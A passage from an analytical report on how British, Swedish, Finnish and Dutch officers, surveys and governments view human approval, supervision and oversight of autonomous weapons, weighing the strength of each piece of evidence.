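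Critics say phrases like "context-appropriate" can be applied to almost any weapon. The House of Lords committee called context-appropriate human control "a difficult concept to define", and thought the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons made it harder for Britain to form meaningful policy. The Dutch advisers had a similar doubt about their own preferred term, meaningful human control. They wrote that linking lawful use to it was not specific enough to determine in practice whether such control existed.

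The ministries reply that control has to vary with the context. The British government said that when and how people are involved should depend on factors such as the purpose of the weapon, the surroundings, the threat and the risks of the system's behaviour. It thought that fighting at sea, or defence against fast missiles, might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. The Dutch ministers used nearly the same comparison to explain why they would not define meaningful human control.

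One fixed rule for all weapons would work badly. If every shot needed a person's approval, a ship might be unable to defend itself. If the limits suitable for a ship's gun applied everywhere, a munition could search for and attack vehicles in a suburb. The amount of control should therefore vary, but a government could still state a minimum for each kind of situation. France expects people to limit every mission in time and space, but lets the actual limits depend on the circumstances.

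Vague wording may help diplomats agree, but it is less useful to the commander of the loitering munition, who must decide before launch what should happen if the link fails. The British ministry said it would not list acceptable weapons because developers can carry out the same concept well or badly. That is a fair objection to a list, but the ministry could still tell commanders when a munition may keep searching for vehicles that nobody can see.

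## British officers on the record, 2020 to 2025

The British evidence here consists of officers' public statements in lectures, interviews, parliamentary hearings and one essay. It includes no survey or interview study of serving personnel. Seven officers wanted the armed forces to use robots or AI more. Two of them, both in the Royal Air Force (RAF), also questioned the human's place in the decision to attack. Beldon thought it might one day be right for machines to decide to kill, and Group Captain Andrew Tidmarsh asked whether a person always helps at the moment of attack.

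These officers' statements show what a senior officer could say in public, but they are a poor guide to how many others in the armed forces agreed. Most of the seven were senior, and part of their job was to explain government policy. An ambitious officer who thought the policy wrong had good reason to keep quiet. Officers who write essays about autonomous weapons also presumably have stronger views than those who don't. None of the seven was a sergeant or lieutenant who might have to operate such weapons.

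### Calls for more robots

In November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, told Sky News that Britain would use autonomous platforms and robotics "wherever we can". He suspected that robots might make up 30,000 of a future army of 120,000, but added "who knows". Twelve days later, campaigners quoted the interview to the defence secretary in Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* (2020). They said it seemed to conflict with the ministry's policy of not developing systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon's chain of command and control, and asked whether that policy had changed. According to Article 36, the government replied in January 2021 that human control should be the focus of international discussion.

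The conflict is less clear than the campaigners suggested. Robots would make up a quarter of the army Carter imagined, but in the remarks the campaigners quoted, he did not say what the robots would do. Some might carry ammunition. Others might drive themselves into position and wait for a soldier to fire, so a human would still approve every shot. This would become difficult with thousands of armed robots, because each would need somebody's attention, and one reason to buy robots is to need fewer soldiers. Carter clearly supported more autonomy, but it is unclear whether he was willing to give up human approval to get it.

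The RAF's slogan for future aircraft is "uncrewed where we can, crewed where we must". An RAF speaker explained it in the *Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2025), given that October at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. The next British fighter will have a pilot, who will stay out of the worst danger and direct cheaper drones flying ahead. The speaker gave a technical reason for keeping the pilot: it is easier to automate an aircraft designed for a crew than to put a person into one designed without a crew. The speaker also wanted AI to help commanders decide faster, and mentioned algorithms that solve complex planning problems 12 million times faster than a human.

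The slogan is about who sits in the aircraft. A drone with no crew can still need a pilot in another aircraft to approve its shot, and a crewed fighter can launch a missile that finds its own target.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who by then held Carter's old post, also backed more autonomy in a speech at RUSI that December. In *Chief of the Defence Staff speech*, Knighton (2025) said he wanted expensive platforms "augmented by cheaper autonomous systems" that the forces could adapt easily and acquire in large numbers. He thought Britain must exploit AI to avoid being outperformed in "intelligence wars". He did not mention human approval of attacks.

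General Sir Jim Hockenhull, the head of Strategic Command, described a more limited use of AI. In an interview for Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, he praised it for helping analysts identify targets quickly and accurately. An analyst who uses such a tool still takes part in the decision, but may be less careful if the tool is usually right.

### The remark about machines hunting humans

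According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, a senior British military official said in a London lecture in December 2025 that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". The newspaper did not name the speaker or the venue. Knighton is an obvious candidate, but the government's text of his lecture does not contain the sentence. That text leaves out the question session, which RUSI (2025) recorded, so he may have said it then, but the speaker could equally have been someone else.

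In a report on the armed forces minister, who wanted to be able to take the human out of the loop, the Financial Times quoted a speaker who warned that enemies would probably use autonomous weapons. It presented the speaker as another member of the military establishment who wanted to reopen the debate, but the reported words don't go that far. The warning is a reason to prepare for such weapons, but not necessarily to adopt them.

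Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, had made this point two years earlier. In a hearing published as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), he told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that "you do not need an AWS system to counter an AWS system" (AWS means autonomous weapon system). He said Britain already had defences that would work against such weapons, but would have to keep improving them.

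### What the general told the Lords

Copinger-Symes gave evidence on 7 September 2023 alongside the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, and a senior official, Paul Lincoln. He wanted the forces to adopt AI as fast as possible, within an ethical framework. Most of the ministry's military AI was still in research and development, but British forces had used commercial tools during the recent evacuation from Sudan to find safe places and gatherings of civilians.

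When he described how people would keep such systems safe, he talked mostly about work done before anyone uses them. For example, software trained to recognise enemy tanks from pictures taken in Europe may learn to associate tanks with a dark green background and miss one in the desert. Developers can add artificial images of tanks in deserts, jungles and snow to the training data. He conceded that this would reduce such biases but could never eliminate them.

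A machine that keeps learning after the army deploys it is a harder case. Copinger-Symes said that if a system taught itself to do something new, the ministry would have to repeat its checks that it was safe and responsible. Officials were considering how to do this in the field, but "we are probably not there yet". He was also cautious because soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust.

Lord Houghton, a retired general who had once held Carter's post, feared that strict rules would deny Britain the advantages of AI, because the benefits might be greatest where the technical risk was also greatest. He asked the minister whether the rules should allow more leeway. Copinger-Symes, answering after his two colleagues, said that humanitarian law "does not ask us to lose". He called for more experiments and faster learning in procurement, but did not ask for looser rules on weapons.

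The committee came closest to discussing human approval when Lord Fairfax described an attack by 100,000 small drones. The question was whether a person's decision to release a defensive swarm would be enough human involvement if the swarm then chose how to engage the attackers. Cartlidge thought this was arguably acceptable if the swarm kept to tight parameters. Lincoln compared the swarm to the Patriot missiles defending Ukraine, which have to react faster than people can. Cartlidge had said earlier that the Phalanx gun was not fully autonomous because someone has to decide to switch it on.

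Copinger-Symes did not join the discussion of the swarm, so his own view of the arrangement is unknown. During the hearing, he neither asked to remove human approval nor insisted on keeping it for every attack. An objection from him would have been surprising, because he was sitting next to a minister who had just defended weapons that fire without human approval.

### Two RAF officers on machines and ethics

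Beldon could disagree more freely because he wrote under a disclaimer that his views were not necessarily the ministry's. The RAF's journal reprinted his 2015 essay in 2022, when he was a group captain, with a new introduction dated that April. He still thought autonomous weapons could make war more humane, provided they applied humanitarian law without error and better than soldiers do. As new evidence, he cited Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where people had ordered and committed the war crimes.

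This supports the argument less than it seems to. Beldon blamed people throughout the Russian chain of command, and commanders who are willing to attack civilians are unlikely to buy a machine designed not to. The argument works better for an army that tries to obey the law and sometimes fails because its soldiers are exhausted or afraid, but even there nobody has shown that a machine would do better. Beldon had noticed the same gap in his original essay, where he wrote that the case made by Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who favours such weapons, relied mainly on the failings of humans and not on the "as yet unproven virtues" of machines. In 2022 Beldon admitted that AI had developed more slowly than he had expected.

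Beldon was right that British policy was changing. In November 2021 Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, had told the Lords that Britain "does not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Beldon thought the meaning of this phrase was "open to conjecture" but took it as a sign that Britain was beginning to accept autonomy. Two months after he wrote, the ministry adopted similar wording as policy, but it still ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Beldon wanted Britain to develop machines that could eventually make the decision to kill, which no other officer discussed here openly proposed.

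Tidmarsh tried to test whether machines could reason well about ethics. He was deputy head of strategy and plans at Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and was writing a doctoral thesis on the future of lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2025 he described his experiments to APPG AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. His evidence appears in the group's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025).

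The British Army had used a set of difficult military scenarios to test how closely its officers' judgement matched its values. Tidmarsh gave the same test to AI models, and they matched the Army's values more closely than the officers had, in some cases almost perfectly. In another experiment, AI models were more sensitive than people to the morally important features of scenes shown very briefly. The models also scored higher on empathy and honesty and lower on psychopathy and narcissism.

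Tidmarsh gave the group no scores or sample sizes. More importantly, choosing the approved answer to a written dilemma is a different task from controlling a weapon. The model can read in the scenario who the people are and what they are doing, but a drone has to work this out from a camera image that may be blurred or deliberately misleading. The Estonian interviewees had doubted this ability. The experiment with brief scenes is closer to the drone's task, but noticing that a picture has moral significance does not establish that the man in it is a soldier. It is also unclear what a low psychopathy score means for software that can produce whatever answers would earn a good result on a questionnaire.

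His conclusion was more cautious than his results might suggest. He said he was "absolutely not" proposing to abandon human control, but wanted people to "think carefully about where to apply it". He thought they should ask whether the human is in the right part of the loop, instead of the usual question of whether there is a human in it. When time is short, a person in the wrong place may increase the risk. In his view, people should remain responsible for the commander's intent, the limits of the operation, decisions about escalation and accountability for the result.

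This reasoning fits a ship's gun like the Goalkeeper, whose operator has almost no time to judge a missile. It is unclear whether it also fits the munition that searches farmland for armoured vehicles. If that munition's operator has half a minute to look at the image, it may make sense to put a human at the end of the process.

Tidmarsh therefore supported more autonomy and seems to have been willing to give up human approval of individual attacks in some urgent situations, though he never named a weapon or situation. His position is compatible with the British policy of 2022 and resembles the Dutch position of 2016. According to APPG AI's summary of his evidence, humans would still make "the authoritative moral/legal judgement", but he was less firm about this in his own answers.

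### The Dstl attitude scale

The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) was involved in research that produced a questionnaire on attitudes to AI in defence. The researchers wanted to measure public opinion, so their work does not replace the missing survey of British personnel. In April 2022 they recruited 1,590 adults aged up to 75 through a commercial online panel and paid them a small fee. They recorded respondents' age, gender, employment and income, but not whether they had served in the armed forces.

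Respondents rated 29 statements about what AI in defence could do, such as save lives or make errors that lead to collateral damage. The researchers kept the 15 that worked best together statistically, nine about good outcomes and six about bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was about 3.6 for the good outcomes and 3.7 for the bad. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so people who expected good outcomes were about as likely as anyone else to expect bad ones.

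Researchers could give the same 15 statements to soldiers and compare the answers, but they would learn little about human control. One of the original 29 statements was that AI could "override essential human input in critical situations", but the researchers who shortened the list dropped it because it was too weakly related to the others.

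## Surveys of Swedish cadets and Finnish staff officers

Swedish cadets surveyed for a student thesis found an attack harder to defend ethically the more autonomous the weapon was, but the results do not establish how much autonomy they considered too much. Experienced Finnish staff officers wanted to use AI for much more than routine work, as long as people stayed involved in the decisions. They were not asked to choose between having a person approve an attack and having a person supervise it.

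### Two attacks that affect civilians

*Autonomins baksida* (roughly, "the downside of autonomy") is a student thesis on future Swedish officers with different professional backgrounds. They read two fictitious scenarios in which attacks affected civilians, one about the rule of distinction and the other about proportionality. In each, they judged attacks carried out with different degrees of autonomy.

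Including both rules was sensible because a better camera might help a machine tell a farmer from a fighter, but not judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. The thesis's summary draws a single conclusion from the two scenarios, that ethical defensibility falls as autonomy rises. It does not give the size of the effect or report whether respondents' backgrounds made a difference.

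Cadets with very different opinions can all give lower scores as human control decreases. In an invented example, two cadets rate how defensible an attack is from 1 to 5. One gives 5 to an attack that a person approves, 4 to one that a person supervises and 3 to one that nobody supervises. The other gives 2, 1 and 1. The second cadet would not defend even the attack that a person approves, while the first finds none of the three indefensible.

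The result also differs from the closest Dutch one. In Verdiesen's survey, defence staff rated a drone strike as about equally fair whether a person or a machine carried it out. Each of them read only one version, while the Swedish respondents judged several degrees of autonomy in the same scenario. Comparing each person's answers with one another reduces the effect of unusually harsh judges, but it also lets respondents see what the study is about. A cadet who has just rated an attack with a human operator may feel that the autonomous one ought to score lower. Verdiesen's respondents had no other version to compare, which may explain part of the difference. "Fair" and "ethically defensible" also differ slightly in meaning, and cadets have less experience than most ministry staff.

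The cadets' answers seem fairly conventional for Sweden, although the evidence for this is one researcher's impression of his field rather than a measurement of opinion. Peter Bovet Emanuel, who defended a doctoral thesis on AI in military targeting in May 2025, described the dominant view as one in which humans "remain in control and make the final decisions". He said in the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025) that his own research challenged this assumption.

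A master's thesis from the same university, *Potential AI Application In The Swedish Army*, examined army officers' accounts of military experience and discussed the holiness of human life. The Estonian officers Pekarev interviewed had said little about morality, but the thesis is not good evidence that Swedish officers bring up the subject unprompted, because the holiness of life was part of its theoretical framework.

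### Swedish policy

The Swedish government has said fairly little about human control. In March 2024 Sweden (2024) told the Geneva experts that it supported the two-tier approach, but it set no standard of human control. It called the CCW the appropriate forum and regretted that states had not given the experts 20 days of meetings that year. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that the government had kept a low profile and had not committed to working for a new treaty. In September 2025 Sweden joined a joint statement in favour of negotiations.

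FRND is a Swedish government delegation on international law and disarmament. In its *Rapport med förslag om svenskt agerande vad gäller Dödliga autonoma vapensystem (LAWS)* (2021), a working group that the Government Offices set up in November 2020 proposed steps towards an effective ban on weapons incompatible with international law. Another report for FRND observed that nobody seemed to have developed or fielded a fully autonomous weapon. It described the debate as sprawling because people were discussing a vague term for weapons that did not exist. The report can hardly have counted the Harpy as fully autonomous, so its threshold must have been closer to the old British one than to the Dutch.

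The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) tried to break meaningful human control into parts. FOI's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists seven elements:

- control of the context in which the weapon operates
- understanding of the weapon
- understanding of the environment
- predictability and reliability
- human supervision and the ability to intervene
- accountability
- ethical considerations

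More autonomy most obviously reduces the fifth element. A commander who sends an unsupervised weapon into an area may still understand the weapon well, know who lives there and be accountable for the result. If the cadets rated the autonomous attacks lower only because nobody could intervene, strengthening the other elements would not satisfy them. But if they assumed that autonomy meant losing all seven elements, they might accept a well-tested weapon in an empty area.

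The cadets' answers do not conflict with Swedish policy, partly because the cadets judged particular attacks, while the two-tier approach sorts weapons by whether anyone can use them lawfully. A soldier can commit a war crime with a rifle, but that does not put rifles in the prohibited tier. Similarly, a cadet could condemn an autonomous attack that harms civilians and still want the army to own the weapon for use against ships. The 2024 statement also did not specify how much human involvement was enough, so the cadets cannot be called stricter or more lenient than their government.

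### What the Finnish staff officers answered

The Finnish respondents were much more experienced. They were students on the General Staff Officer Course, which officers from all branches of the Defence Forces and the Border Guard attend after ten to fifteen years of service. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, reported surveys of the course from 2023 and 2025. In total 134 officers answered, or 69% of those invited. They rated six statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Three were about AI:

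1. Advanced AI could run precisely defined and limited military operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers.
2. The use of AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring.
3. The respondent could rely directly on a common operational picture (a shared view of where friendly and enemy forces are) that an AI system had produced.

The other three were about cyber and electronic warfare. No statement described a weapon that selects and attacks targets. The first statement in a sense reverses the usual question, because it puts a machine in command of people.

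Turunen and Keinonen worded the questions on the assumption that no law prevented the proposal and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This removes two obvious reasons to say no, which probably made the answers more favourable, but it also helps to isolate the officers' ethical and practical objections.

About 68% of the respondents, or around 90 people, explained their answers in writing. On the first statement, many wrote that AI cannot and should not decide for humans, especially about human lives, lethal force or legal liability. Several added that responsibility for lethal force must always lie with a person. They were more willing to let AI plan, build a picture of the situation, and model options and risks.

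Some of the officers made exceptions. One suggestion was that AI could issue an order just as well as a human if there was practically no alternative to the action. Another was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. This second suggestion would keep soldiers from having to take orders from a machine, but by itself it would still allow an AI to direct a swarm of armed drones without a person choosing any of the targets.

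The answers on the operational picture were more conditional. Many officers would trust it only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI could combine far more data than a person and make fewer mistakes, but others wanted a human to do the final analysis.

### On the loop or in it

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks if humans remain involved in the decisions, which they call "Human-on-the-Loop". That term normally refers to supervision, but the written answers often describe stricter human control. In Turunen and Keinonen's summary, AI can support a decision "but humans should always have the last word", and they connect this with having a human in the loop.

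The survey does not show whether the officers wanted people to approve attacks or to supervise the weapons, or what share would accept each, because none of its six statements offered approval, supervision and no involvement as alternatives. The finding is better read as broad support for keeping people in the decision than as a preference for supervision over approval.

Turunen and Keinonen argue that a military commander will in any case decide whether to use an AI-operated weapon, so decision-making "will remain with a human". This is close to the Dutch position of 2016. Under this view, launching an unsupervised munition would count as a human decision even if nobody saw the target afterwards. For the munition that searches farmland for armoured vehicles, "the last word" could mean approving each dive, being able to call one off, or having ordered the launch. An officer could accept the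 last of these and reject an AI that commands soldiers without contradiction.

### Why officers want both more AI and a human

Someone can strongly support using AI for tasks far more demanding than routine monitoring and still insist that a human decide and answer for the result. In a brigade headquarters, for example, software could combine drone video with radar tracks, suggest three ways to stop an advancing battalion and estimate the losses from each. The commander would still choose the plan and order the attack. Most of the reasons the Finnish officers gave for using AI, such as speed and efficiency, apply to the software's part of this job, and most of their reasons for keeping a human apply to the commander's.

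Supervision could also be a compromise between speed and safety, because a supervisor delays only the shots that look wrong instead of holding up every shot for approval. An officer who expects the enemy to act fast and the machine to make mistakes therefore has a practical reason, separate from any ethical one, to prefer a human on the loop. Turunen and Keinonen add that AI cannot replace a leader's example or motivate soldiers.

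The two wishes can still conflict. If the software mistakes a row of farm lorries for rocket launchers, the commander who approves the strike may be looking at a picture made by the same software. Systems that officers can understand, which they ask for, would partly solve this problem. But Turunen and Keinonen warn that software which learns from experience may change in ways that neither its designer nor its user can trace. They also concede that human involvement and transparency are hard to achieve without losing some of the military benefit.

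Mononen and Pulkka's *Näkemyksiä Naton uusista teknologioista, laaja-alaisista taidoista ja niiden oppimismenetelmistä* reports a separate Finnish survey of 48 students on the same course, conducted in April and May 2024. The students rated on a five-point scale how usable each technology would be in the Finnish forces by 2030. AI got one of the top two scores from 81.3% of them, the highest share for any technology on the list, compared with 66.7% for autonomous systems and robots and 39.6% for hypersonic weapons. Autonomous systems could include supply vehicles, so these figures do not measure approval of autonomous weapons.

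Mononen and Pulkka also interviewed seven researchers and professors at Finnish military schools. One said that guarding the same area day after day is so dull that a human guard starts to nod off. The interviewees expected that future systems might distinguish enemy units from friendly ones and rank targets. They described current military autonomy as mostly low-level, with people still needed in the process. The question of how much decision-making power to give an AI that could act alone in an attack also came up in the interviews but went unanswered.

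### Two classes, two years apart

The Finnish officers' view of the second statement, on whether to limit AI to routine tasks, shifted in the autumn 2025 answers. Most of the responses now favoured using AI as widely as possible. Officers argued that not every country would hold back, so limits would only give an adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen call this a "significant change", but they counted answers and do not report a statistical test, so "significant" presumably means large.

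The 2023 and 2025 surveys covered different classes of Finnish officers, so the difference in their answers doesn't show that individual officers changed their minds. The second class may have contained more people who already liked AI, perhaps because more of them had worked with it.

Small classes also differ by chance. Suppose that each had 67 respondents (half of 134, for illustration) and that every officer in both years had the same 50% chance of rejecting the limit. The usual margin for the difference between the two shares would be

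1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 67 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 67) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points. About one time in twenty, the two classes would differ by more than that even though officers' views had not moved at all. The shift in the written reasons makes pure chance less likely, since the 2025 class also argued differently. Many things happened between the surveys that could have changed a whole generation's opinion, including two more years of war in Ukraine and much better AI tools. The survey cannot separate these influences from differences between the classes.

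Nearly a third of those invited did not answer. The rest answered through the learning platform of their university, where Keinonen, a lieutenant colonel, teaches cyber and information operations. Some students may have been reluctant to tell their university that AI was overrated.

The shift concerned the range of tasks. An officer could oppose the limit to routine work and still want to approve every attack, so the 2025 answers are not evidence that Finnish officers had become more willing to give up human control.

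### Finnish policy

In May 2024, between the two surveys, Finland's government told the United Nations that it was "vital that humans retain the decision on the use of force" (Finland 2024), which is almost what many of the officers wrote. Finland would outlaw weapons that operate without any form of human involvement and outside a responsible chain of command, such as systems that can set their own objectives, or that change or carry out their mission without a human having validated the initial programme or mission framework. These details are more permissive than the general statement, because the human validation could come before launch.

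Finland defines autonomy as the ability to perform given tasks in a "self-sufficient and self-governing manner", including freedom to plan the tasks and subtasks. Armies already give people this kind of freedom under mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. A Norwegian bachelor's thesis, *Implementing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems Into Mission Command Leadership* (2023), examines how compatible autonomous weapons are with mission command. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a lieutenant can usually tell when the situation has changed so much that the order no longer makes sense. To address this, Finland requires human approval for any substantial change to the mission.

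The Finnish government does not always require a constant link between people and the weapon, so an officer who wanted to approve every attack would be stricter than the government, while one who thought a carefully limited launch order was enough would be close to its position. The comments that Turunen and Keinonen summarise are consistent with either view.

Another of their statements was that forces should refrain from cyber operations if they do not know the consequences precisely. Some officers replied that nobody knows the full consequences of artillery fire either, and that the usual checks on the target and the expected civilian harm were enough. Others would take greater risks when the state's existence was at stake and be more careful in offensive operations. These views may conflict with Finland's submission, which calls for assurance that an autonomous weapon will act in a foreseeable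 manner and makes no exception for a war of survival. The two positions are partly compatible, since a weapon can behave exactly as expected and still have uncertain effects. But officers who applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons might want to relax the requirement when Finland was in most danger.

The Finnish officers had Russia in mind as the adversary. Finland's government hopes to deal with that problem by bringing countries that develop, produce and use these weapons into an agreement, and would accept a political one. Accepting a political agreement makes some sense. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that states will get further with the great powers through non-binding rules than through a treaty. But it also reports that Russia opposes both, so a political agreement may fail with the country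 that matters most to Finnish officers.

Turunen and Keinonen draw the harsher conclusion that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives the enemy a significant advantage. Their respondents' answers only partly support this. The officers did not want to fall behind, but many also wanted a human to be responsible for lethal force. The government wants Finland to be free to develop weapons for its defence, but only if they comply with international law, which leaves less room for giving up moral limits to gain a military advantage.

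## Dutch Army interviews on how oversight would work, 2021 to 2025

The 2017 survey of Dutch defence staff covered how they felt about an autonomous drone, but not who should control it or how. Later Dutch research addressed those questions. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) describes which people and institutions would check such a weapon before, during and after its use, and identifies gaps in that oversight while the weapon is operating. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (2025), Schipper asked people connected with the Royal Netherlands Army how oversight would work in practice. The interviewees relied mainly on the commander, who decides whether to use the weapon and sets its limits, but several doubted that the army had the data and tests a commander would need.

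### From control to oversight

Verdiesen wrote her dissertation at Delft with the army's support, and had attended the Geneva talks as a member of the Dutch delegation. She thought meaningful human control was not enough by itself, partly because different fields use the word "control" differently. In engineering and in the armed forces, it usually means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Under the AIV/CAVV definition, which she kept, nobody can do that once an attack is under way.

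She therefore concentrated on oversight, which includes the institutions that set limits beforehand and demand an explanation afterwards. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum had already proposed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Its main aim is accountability, meaning that people must explain their actions to a body that can judge them and impose sanctions.

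Oversight in this sense is easier to provide than direct control, because much of it takes place when the weapon is not in the air. But it protects people less directly. An investigation can establish why a drone killed a shepherd and may prevent a second death, but an operator who refused the shot would have prevented the first. Oversight would therefore be a poor substitute for meaningful human control, and Verdiesen presents it as a complement.

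### Soldiers clearing a road

Verdiesen also used value deliberation to find out which values experts thought were at stake and whether discussing them changed anyone's view of a particular weapon. Participants answered a questionnaire about a scenario, discussed online which values mattered in it and why, and then ranked several courses of action in a second questionnaire.

In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices while an armed drone protects them. The drone flies by itself, carries air-to-ground missiles, and has software that recognises faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. The options included these:

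- The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and attacks by itself.
- The drone also identifies all three people behind the rock as members of an enemy group, with 99% confidence, and attacks by itself.
- The drone makes the same identification, sends it to the commander and asks permission to attack.
- None of the options is acceptable.

The second and third options contain the same evidence about the same people, so anyone who prefers the third wants a person to approve the attack even when the machine's confidence is almost total. The 2017 survey did not include this comparison. Waiting for approval is also risky here, because the people behind the rock may open fire while the commander is looking at the picture.

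Verdiesen invited 33 experts, of whom 14 took part in two separate sessions. Only three of them were military. The rest included researchers, policymakers, and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Five of the 14 had worked with drones. She discarded two sets of answers because one participant had skipped the first questionnaire and another had finished the second before the discussion began.

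With twelve usable answers, one person changing their mind shifts a result by 8 percentage points. Both groups held the discussion, so answers could also have changed between the questionnaires because respondents were thinking about the scenario a second time. The study is useful as a trial of the method and a source of arguments, but it provides almost no evidence about military opinion, because at most three respondents were military and Verdiesen had invited them for their knowledge of autonomous systems.

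### Nine points of control

The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework has three layers. The technical layer covers the weapon and its software, the socio-technical layer covers the people who use it and what they need to know, and the governance layer covers the institutions that authorise its use and hold people to account. Each layer has one task before use, one during and one after. Verdiesen matched these nine tasks to the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons.

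| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mandate for the mission | Staff plan and direct attacks through the targeting process | The government evaluates the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Commanders apply rules of engagement and define the area of responsibility | A forward air controller can control the release of a weapon | The unit files an after-action report |
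| Technical | Staff set how freely the weapon may fire | Some guided missiles correct their own course | Staff assess the damage |

The tasks depend on one another. If the rules of engagement are vague, the operator cannot set sensible limits, and if nobody assesses the damage, the after-action report will have little in it.

An autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. Nobody controls the particular actions the weapon takes to reach its goal, and no independent institution monitors it during those actions. The first gap follows from the AIV/CAVV definition. She regards it as an open question whether an operator who can intervene could effectively supervise such a fast and complex system.

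The armed forces run the targeting process themselves. Verdiesen notes that no independent institution monitors it when they use ordinary weapons, so the lack of independent oversight is not specific to autonomous ones. It is also hard to see what an outside inspector could do during an attack that lasts thirty seconds.

### The road patrol under the framework

If the Dutch army used the drone from the scenario, the weapon review committee would first have to decide whether the drone could be used lawfully. The UN or NATO mandate would authorise the mission but would not specify particular weapons. The commander would then apply the rules of engagement to this road, probably with a legal adviser's help, and set the area, the duration and the behaviour that counts as a threat. An operator would enter these limits and the zones the drone must avoid, and a second person could check the entries.

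Once the drone detects the movement, most of the process takes place in the technical layer, where the software compares the camera image with its criteria and either attacks or holds fire. A person has a task in the socio-technical layer only if the commander has set the drone to require permission. The targeting process may have established that people who aim weapons at the patrol are lawful targets, but it cannot establish whether the long object behind the rock is a rifle or a shepherd's stick.

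After an attack, staff would assess the damage and try to find out who had died. The commander would file an after-action report, which the military police pass to the public prosecutor. According to Schipper, the ministry must stop its own investigation of a suspected crime if the prosecutor takes over. If the attack was lawful but killed civilians, the ministry may pay their families voluntarily.

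The lessons should then reach the people who plan the next patrol. Verdiesen found that this often fails at the highest level, because the mandate comes from the UN or NATO but individual countries do the evaluation. She suggests that a weapon review committee, which usually examines weapons before purchase, could also follow up on the findings.

Verdiesen adds a method called the Glass Box to make the checks concrete. It treats the weapon's software as a black box, either because the manufacturer keeps it secret or because the people responsible for oversight lack the training to understand it. Those people translate a value into rules about things they can observe. "Protect civilians" might become "do not attack outside the road corridor", and then "release no missile beyond these coordinates". After the flight, they compare what the drone did with the rules. Verdiesen modelled such checks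 for mission planning and evaluation in a computer simulation, but wrote that the framework itself still needed structured validation.

### Eleven interviews, few of them about experience

Kjell Schipper, a civilian master's student at Radboud University, tried to find out how the framework would work in an actual army. Schipper analysed three policy documents, from the Dutch parliament, NATO and AIV/CAVV, and drew on eleven interviews from April and May 2025. The interviewees were two policymakers from the defence ministry, two legal advisers, four operational commanders involved in innovation or autonomy, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose interview came from a related study. Several had more than one role. One captain, for example, also built AI models.

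Schipper chose the interviewees for their expertise and rarely reports how many shared a view, so an opinion in the thesis may belong to one person. The interviews cannot show what the army as a whole thinks, but they are better evidence about its procedures. A legal officer who reports that the army has no settled way to review a software update is describing their own work, and a few such reports may be enough to establish that the procedure is missing.

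The army was still experimenting with these weapons, however, so the interviewees mostly described how they expected oversight to work. Schipper also had no access to classified material, which might contain solutions to some of the problems they raised. People who work on military innovation, including a former officer who had moved to the drone industry, may be more hopeful about autonomy than their colleagues.

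### Limits before launch

Much of the human control that interviewees described happens before the weapon is used. "You first build the framework. And only then the permission," one interviewee said. The former officer in the drone industry said a commander and specialist staff would specify the area, the period and the permitted targets, and could also require a report or a person's approval before an attack.

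A legal policymaker wanted stricter rules as a weapon's autonomy or the complexity of its environment increased. A Goalkeeper on the open sea could reasonably operate by itself, but a Patriot battery on land might mistake an airliner for a target. A weapon's inability to recognise civilians might not matter on a stretch of the Ukrainian front that they had left. This view is close to the ministers' position of 2022.

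Other interviewees were stricter. One wanted to keep a human in the loop because machines could not identify targets well enough, but admitted that humans sometimes can't either. An officer said that the acceptable harm to civilians depends on the importance of the target, the circumstances and experience, and that "a device cannot assess that."

A former commander who now worked in industry suggested a compromise, in which the weapon holds fire when its confidence is low and refers the case to a person if it has a connection. This would help if a drone gave the people behind the rock a score of 60%, but not if it wrongly gave them 99%, because a score that high would not trigger a referral.

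Even so, the interviewees did not oppose autonomy. They expected enemies to jam radio links, and the army had few people to cover large areas. One argued that doing without autonomous weapons would be unethical too, because Dutch soldiers would be "completely slaughtered". Interviewees also discussed what a drone should do when it loses its link, and pointed to Ukrainian drones that fly the last stretch to a target by themselves to get past jamming. A legal policymaker worried that manufacturers would extend that stretch from one mile to two and then three, and wondered where this would stop.

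Distance alone may be the wrong limit, because it doesn't determine whether a person selects the target. When an operator has already chosen a tank, a drone can follow it for three miles without making that selection itself. But a loitering munition that loses its link while still searching has to select the target itself, even if the target is close by.

### Who answers for the result

Interviewees generally placed responsibility with the commander who holds the mandate and decides how much freedom to give the machine. They made this conditional on what one called "a level of predictability", because nobody can fairly be held responsible for a failure they could not have foreseen.

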